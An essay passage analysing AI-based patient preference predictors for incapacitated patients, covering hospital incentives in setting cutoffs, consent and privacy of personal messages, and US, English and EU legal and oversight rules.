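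Earp and colleagues argue that a P4 might partly pay for itself, and they count prolonged hospital stays among the costs of the present system. Savings are welcome if patients didn't want the treatment, but they also give buyers a reason to prefer a predictor that recommends stopping treatment. No AI surrogate is in use, so there is no evidence that anyone has abused one in this way.

A hospital could recommend more DNR orders without falsifying any predictions. Suppose 100 patients have scores between 67% and 80% for wanting a DNR order, with an average of 73%. A hospital that considers a mistaken DNR recommendation four times as bad as unwanted CPR uses a cutoff of 80% and recommends no orders for these patients. If its managers decide that the mistake is only twice as bad, the cutoff falls to 67%. The hospital then recommends orders for all 100, and 27 of those recommendations are wrong.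 The change would look like an improvement because the scores are as well calibrated as before and accuracy for these patients rises from 27% to 73%.

A hospital could also choose when to consult the predictor. Suppose it does so only when a family wants to continue expensive treatment, and that 70 out of 100 such families are right about the patient's wishes. The predictions of a 70% accurate predictor would conflict with 21 of the families who are right and 21 of those who are wrong. If all 42 gave way, 21 patients would lose treatment they wanted. Even though the predictor is unbiased, the hospital would be using it only to argue for stopping treatment.

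The choice of software matters too, because language models differ in how aggressive a treatment they recommend by default. Basu notes that developers' published model descriptions and companies' regulatory filings don't currently cover this. A hospital could therefore buy a model that tends to recommend less treatment without patients finding out.

Defaults could also influence relatives' decisions. Howard and colleagues suggest a "soft" default, in which doctors propose the predicted treatment and go ahead unless the surrogate objects. This would help relatives who have no idea what the patient wanted, and confident relatives could still say no. But Halpern and colleagues, whom they cite, found that default options in advance directives influence the goals patients set for their own care. An exhausted relative may be at least as easy to influence. If the default is to stop treatment, the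 patient could die because her son didn't feel able to argue, so doctors should never treat silence as agreement to stop.

Howard and colleagues also suggest an independent board to oversee a PPP. The board could set the cutoffs and require hospitals to offer predictions to all eligible families, including those who want to stop treatment.

### How optional would it be?

Proponents answer many of these worries by saying that nobody would have to use a P4. In Earp and colleagues' proposal, families could decline to consider its output, and hospital policies would keep doctors and relatives responsible for the decision. They argue that critics who assume the P4 would be in charge present a false choice, because it could be useful as one source of evidence among several.

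Using a prediction would be voluntary under the proposal, but it would be hard to ignore once it was in the patient's chart. S's husband could refuse to look at it, but her doctors might already have read it, and her parents could quote it to him. Doctors might expect to have to explain why they ignored a 90% prediction, but probably not why they followed it. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues add that courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so doctors might feel bound by a P4.

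Families have more of a real choice about using the predictor if they decide before anyone runs it. Earp and colleagues make a sensible exception for patients known to have wanted a P4, for whom it should be used by default. Most surrogates in Howard's interviews might object, since they wanted to decide for themselves whether to use it. Howard and colleagues suggest that patients and surrogates discuss its use in advance, and that a patient who can't agree with their surrogate consider naming someone else.

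Families who want a prediction should first write down what they think the patient would choose, and why. The prediction could still sway them, but they would have a record of what they believed beforehand. The nine changes of mind about CPR were discovered only because the participants had recorded their own choices first.

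## What consent, law and oversight would apply?

Somebody has to let the hospital make a prediction before S's family can decide whether to look at it. A PPP needs only a few facts about her, but a P4 needs her messages. Berger, a critic whom Earp and colleagues (2026) answer, asks who should have access to a patient's texts and private emails, and whether wanting to help the patient justifies searching so deeply through their digital life.

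Their main answer is that the right to privacy includes the right to share. A person with capacity can give specific permission in advance. She might allow a P4 to use her medical records but not her old social media posts, and decide how much weight its predictions should have against her relatives' views.

Most people will not have done this. For them, Earp and colleagues listed four options in 2024: ask a human surrogate for permission, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or don't use a P4. They didn't choose among these, but they insisted on following local law at first. By 2026 they wanted the patient or her surrogate to consent explicitly to the use of each type of data.

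Relying on a surrogate's permission would give S's doctors the most data, but her surrogate is her husband, who is not neutral. He could bias the prediction without lying if he released her messages to him and withheld her messages to her parents. He might also discover things she had chosen not to tell him. A fairer rule would make him accept or refuse whole categories, such as all her emails, before anyone runs the model. Even then, the legal power to make someone's medical decisions doesn't necessarily include the power to open their email account.

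Public posts are easier to get, but people write them for an audience. Earp and colleagues concede that a P4 limited to public posts may be less accurate. In Europe, data protection law also covers much of what people post publicly. Using private messages without anyone's permission is the hardest option to defend, especially since doctors could still consult a PPP, which doesn't need those messages.

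### What a local model protects

Several capable language models can run on a hospital's own computers, so S's messages would never have to reach an outside company. Earp and colleagues see this as a way to reduce the privacy risk. It addresses a large part of that risk, but it doesn't protect her from curious staff, someone who breaks into the hospital's network, or her own family.

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word. S's mother might ask the P4 about tube feeding and get a sentence that S wrote to a therapist. The hospital could reduce this risk by letting staff ask only about the treatment decision, and by showing relatives the prediction rather than letting them question the P4 freely.

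Someone also has to decide what happens to the model afterwards. Ahmad asks whether it would belong to the patient, the family or the hospital. If S died, her husband might want to keep it and talk to it, and the hospital might want it for research. Her permission to use her messages for a treatment decision would not cover either use. The safest default is to delete the model once the time for any complaint has passed.

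### The people who wrote to her

S can waive her own privacy but not her friends'. Suppose a friend once wrote to her about a drinking problem. Training the P4 only on S's messages would help protect the friend's privacy, but S's replies might mention the drinking too. The replies would also lose some of their meaning, because "yes, exactly, me too" means little without the message it answers.

Asking everyone she ever wrote to would be impractical and would reveal her condition to them. A better compromise would be to keep the full archive closed to human readers and have the software show relatives only passages about illness or treatment, with other people's names hidden. The software would sometimes choose the wrong passage, so relatives would still see some private material.

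People may speak differently if they know someone might later search their conversations. Mertes worries that patients will speak less openly if doctors record them. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors would record only patients who had agreed after a detailed discussion. That safeguard works for consultations, but it doesn't cover a friend who texts the patient, because nobody has that discussion with the friend.

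### Who would be left out?

Requiring advance permission would mainly serve people who plan ahead, though it sounds like the most respectful rule. Suppose 1,000 patients lose capacity and 300 of them have advance directives. If 60% of those 300 had also authorized a P4, but only 5% of the other 700 had, the hospital could build 215 P4s, 180 of them for people who already had a directive.

Accepting a surrogate's permission would include many of the other patients, but not those who have no surrogate. Relying on public data would leave out people who keep their lives private. A PPP gives the most equal access because it can make a prediction for anyone whose basic details the hospital knows.

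Differences in wealth could widen the gap. Earp and colleagues mention that a company or a public service could provide P4s. A company might charge for a long interview about medical values, and these considered answers could produce better predictions than old emails. People who couldn't afford the interview would get a P4 based on whatever they had left behind. If the interview proves to improve predictions, health systems should pay for it. They could also ask for permission at routine checkups, so that consent depends less on who thinks to arrange it.

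### What the medico-legal literature covers

In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues reviewed 16 publications, half of them commentaries. They found more arguments against predictors than for them, but that count doesn't show which side is right. The arguments most relevant to the law concern the confidentiality of training data, predictions that nobody can explain, and a shift of power from families to doctors.

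The second of these could matter a great deal in court. A doctor who can't explain why a model predicted refusal can cite only the model's general accuracy, and S's parents could reply that she was an exception. Refolo and colleagues leave the legal analysis to later research. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an AI surrogate, so lawyers have to reason from rules made for relatives, documents and medical software.

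### Proof in American courts

US state laws give legal force to a valid directive or an authorized surrogate, but not to a prediction. In most cases, the prediction would be information for the surrogate, who would decide with the doctors without involving a judge.

A judge might have to decide in a case like S's, where the family is divided. Missouri's standard in *Cruzan*, clear and convincing evidence, is stricter than the usual one in civil cases, but courts don't attach a percentage to it. A P4 prediction of 80%, or even 95%, therefore wouldn't necessarily meet the standard.

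Nancy Cruzan's case is a better guide. She had told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live as a "vegetable", but Missouri's highest court found this evidence too unreliable. After the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, more friends came forward with memories of what she had said. A local judge then allowed her parents to stop the tube feeding, and she died in December 1990. A search of S's messages might likewise find more of S's own statements.

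A P4's output would face another obstacle in the many American courts that ask whether an expert's method has been tested and how often it is wrong. Developers could give an error rate for P4s in general, but each P4 is a different model, and nobody could have tested S's P4 on the question before the court.

### The US rule on discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. Its regulations, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), apply the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. That would almost certainly include a PPP or a P4.

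Hospitals must not discriminate through such a tool. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce those tools' risk of discrimination. A typical PPP would use at least age and sex, so a hospital would have to examine it. The regulations don't ban these inputs outright.

In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said that, when judging a hospital's efforts to prevent discrimination, it would expect more from a large hospital than a small one and would consider what the developer had disclosed. It would scrutinize the use of race more closely than the use of age, because age more often has a clinical purpose. That reasoning fits a PPP poorly,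 since a PPP would use age to predict what a patient wants, not how well a treatment would work.

The office's main example for race is an equation that estimates kidney function differently for Black patients, which reduced their referrals to specialists. A hospital can switch to an equation without race, or make sure that Black patients don't lose services because of the adjustment. The second solution would be hard to copy for a PPP because using race could lead to complaints from both Black and white patients, so dropping race would be much simpler.

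Disability discrimination is a more serious legal risk. The HHS Office for Civil Rights gives the example of an emergency triage flowchart that screens out disabled people without assessing them individually. A patient preference predictor trained on healthy people's answers could do something similar by predicting that a paralyzed man would refuse a ventilator. If doctors acted on that prediction without looking for evidence about him, the hospital would struggle to defend itself.

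The duties to examine tools and reduce risk apply only to inputs that "measure" a protected trait. A developer could argue that S's emails fall outside these duties because they don't measure her sex or religion, even though a model could infer both. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to sex, but it doesn't list religion.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of these rules concerning gender identity. The section on decision support tools was not among them, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rules remains in force.

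The second change may matter more for predictors. HHS (2026) announced in July 2026 that it was ending "disparate-impact liability" under its regulations for Title VI, the 1964 law against discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the change took effect immediately, and the department did not invite public comment before making it.

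HHS changed the regulations for Title VI but not for Section 1557. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination and for ways to enforce it. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act* argues that Congress modeled Section 1557 on the disparate-impact approach. It is therefore unclear whether Black patients could hold a hospital liable for what seems the most likely kind of failure, in which a model that never used race makes more mistakes about them because their records are thinner.

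### Is a predictor a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want does none of these, so the FDA might have no role. But the prediction would help doctors choose a treatment, and the FDA regulates some software that does that.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision support software. Among other conditions, the software must be for health professionals, who must be able to review the basis of each recommendation themselves so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but these conditions come from the law itself.

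Marchegiani's retriever would probably meet the exemption's conditions most easily, since it shows the patient's own words. A PPP might qualify if doctors could see the survey results behind each estimate. A fine-tuned P4 would have difficulty qualifying, because nobody can reliably trace its answers to particular messages. A version that relatives could question directly would fall outside the exemption, but that would matter only if the FDA considered it a device.

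### England's Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who makes a decision for a patient who lacks capacity must act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, as far as they can reasonably discover them, and consult people close to her where practicable. Being a relative does not in itself give someone a general power to decide for her.

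S's husband and parents don't agree, so the case would probably go to the Court of Protection, which handles disputes about patients who lack decision-making capacity. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that doctors don't need a judge's approval to stop tube feeding if they follow the law and professional guidance and everyone agrees.

A judge could treat a message from S as evidence of her wishes and feelings. The result of a PPP would be weaker evidence, because it is based on data about other people. The Act also forbids anyone to judge a patient's best interests merely from her age or appearance, or from unjustified assumptions about her condition. A doctor who relied on a PPP that knew only S's age, sex and education would come close to breaking that rule. The prediction would be easier to defend if the doctor used it alongside what her family remembered.

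### The EU's delayed rules

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. AI surrogates don't clearly belong in that category, although Ahmad puts them there. One way for a system to qualify is through a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage and public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for health care, but not the prediction of patients' wishes.

The other way is through product law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI in a medical device is high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before it is sold. As in the United States, a developer could argue that predicting a wish has no medical purpose. If regulators disagreed, a predictor that informed decisions about life support would probably need such an assessment, because its mistakes could kill patients. The developer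 would then have to meet the device rules as well as the AI Act's requirements, which include risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight.

None of those high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that weren't ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so a hospital could use an early predictor for years without it meeting the requirements. The European Commission has also proposed limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

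Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, anyone launching a chatbot has had to make clear that it is a chatbot, and anyone using AI-generated imitations of real people has had to label them. A P4 that spoke in S's voice would therefore need a label. The July regulation also lets developers and hospitals use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. That would help a hospital that left ethnicity out of its predictions but still wanted to check them for bias across ethnic groups.

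### Would Ahmad's safeguards work in time?

Ahmad wants hospitals to add their own safeguards, including routine audits that compare error rates across groups, check for calibration drift and end in a public report. These audits could catch a predictor that is repeatedly wrong about the same kind of patient. Analysts would do them separately, so they would take no time at the bedside.

But audits are slow. If a predictor wrongly recommended DNR orders for 10% of patients who want CPR in one group and 20% in another, a hospital would need about 200 patients who want CPR from each group to detect the difference reliably. If it saw 40 a year from a minority group, reaching 200 would take five years, and most of them could never confirm what they wanted. Hospitals would have to pool their results and test the predictor on people with capacity. Managers who kept using a predictor after a bad audit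 should be accountable for its later mistakes.

Ahmad's "moral metadata" would help with individual patients. A note about a DNR order would record who started the conversation, in what language, and whether an interpreter or relatives were present. If the note showed that a son had translated his mother's refusal of CPR, her doctors would know to treat the refusal cautiously. The note could also reveal a breach of the Section 1557 regulations, which restrict the use of relatives as interpreters.

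Writing this down might take a doctor a minute or two, and reading it later would take seconds. As with other required fields, tired staff might click whatever lets them move on, and older notes would lack the information. Still, of Ahmad's proposals, this one probably offers the most benefit for the effort, because it would improve the evidence even if no hospital used a predictor. It would also show which clinician was responsible for a misleading entry.

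Appeals are meant to let people who know the patient challenge a prediction that looks wrong to them. Ms. P's children, for instance, could challenge a recommendation for dialysis that was based on old Facebook posts. Ahmad proposes sending contested predictions to an ethics committee, and elsewhere in the same paper proposes ethics oversight of every recommendation. Overseeing every recommendation would be unworkable when doctors have only hours, because many committees can't meet that quickly.

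A hospital could have one trained person on call and continue life-sustaining treatment until the review was over. But a patient who would have refused a ventilator would stay on it during the review. Most ethics committees only advise, so the treating doctor would remain accountable for the decision.

Confident relatives who speak the local language will appeal more often than others, and an unrepresented patient has nobody to appeal for them. English law offers a partial model. The health service must normally appoint an independent advocate before giving serious, non-urgent treatment to a patient who has no family or friends to consult. Hospitals that use predictors could give such an advocate the right to appeal.

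Ahmad's last proposal is that every model come with a "Moral Assumption Statement", a short note on the ethical trade-offs in its design. Developers might disclose in it that they consider a mistaken DNR recommendation four times as bad as unwanted CPR, or that the model predicts what people wanted before they developed dementia. If someone had to update and sign the note, it would expose a hospital that quietly lowered its cutoff to save money. It would still omit any assumptions the developers hadn't noticed.

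Staff will not read such a statement while making an urgent decision at night, so they should study it before the hospital adopts the predictor. The screen should show the one or two assumptions that matter for the decision at hand. The executive who signs the statement should be answerable for the choices in it.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Earp and colleagues propose keeping doctors and relatives responsible for the decision. This helps prevent doctors from using the software to avoid responsibility, but it could also let developers and managers escape blame for errors that nobody at the bedside could have seen.

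Suppose a P4 gives a 90% chance that a man would refuse CPR. His doctor discusses this with his daughter and writes a DNR order, and he dies when his heart stops. A week later, someone discovers that the hospital had loaded another patient's emails into the P4. Ahmad wants hospitals to record who authorized, reviewed and acted on each recommendation, and such a log would help show where the mistake began.

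The hospital should be responsible for the wrong emails here. If the model had been much less accurate than advertised, the developer should be responsible instead. The doctor should be responsible for checking the prediction against what else was known about the man, and for writing the order. His daughter shouldn't be liable for trusting what the hospital told her, and US state laws generally protect surrogates who act in good faith. But no court appears to have divided the blame for a death like this, and a hospital and developer might try to shift it in advance through their contract.

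If the man had been unrepresented, perhaps nobody would have discovered the mix-up, because no daughter would have asked to see the emails. Hospitals should therefore review every unrepresented patient's death in which a prediction influenced the decision, without waiting for a complaint.
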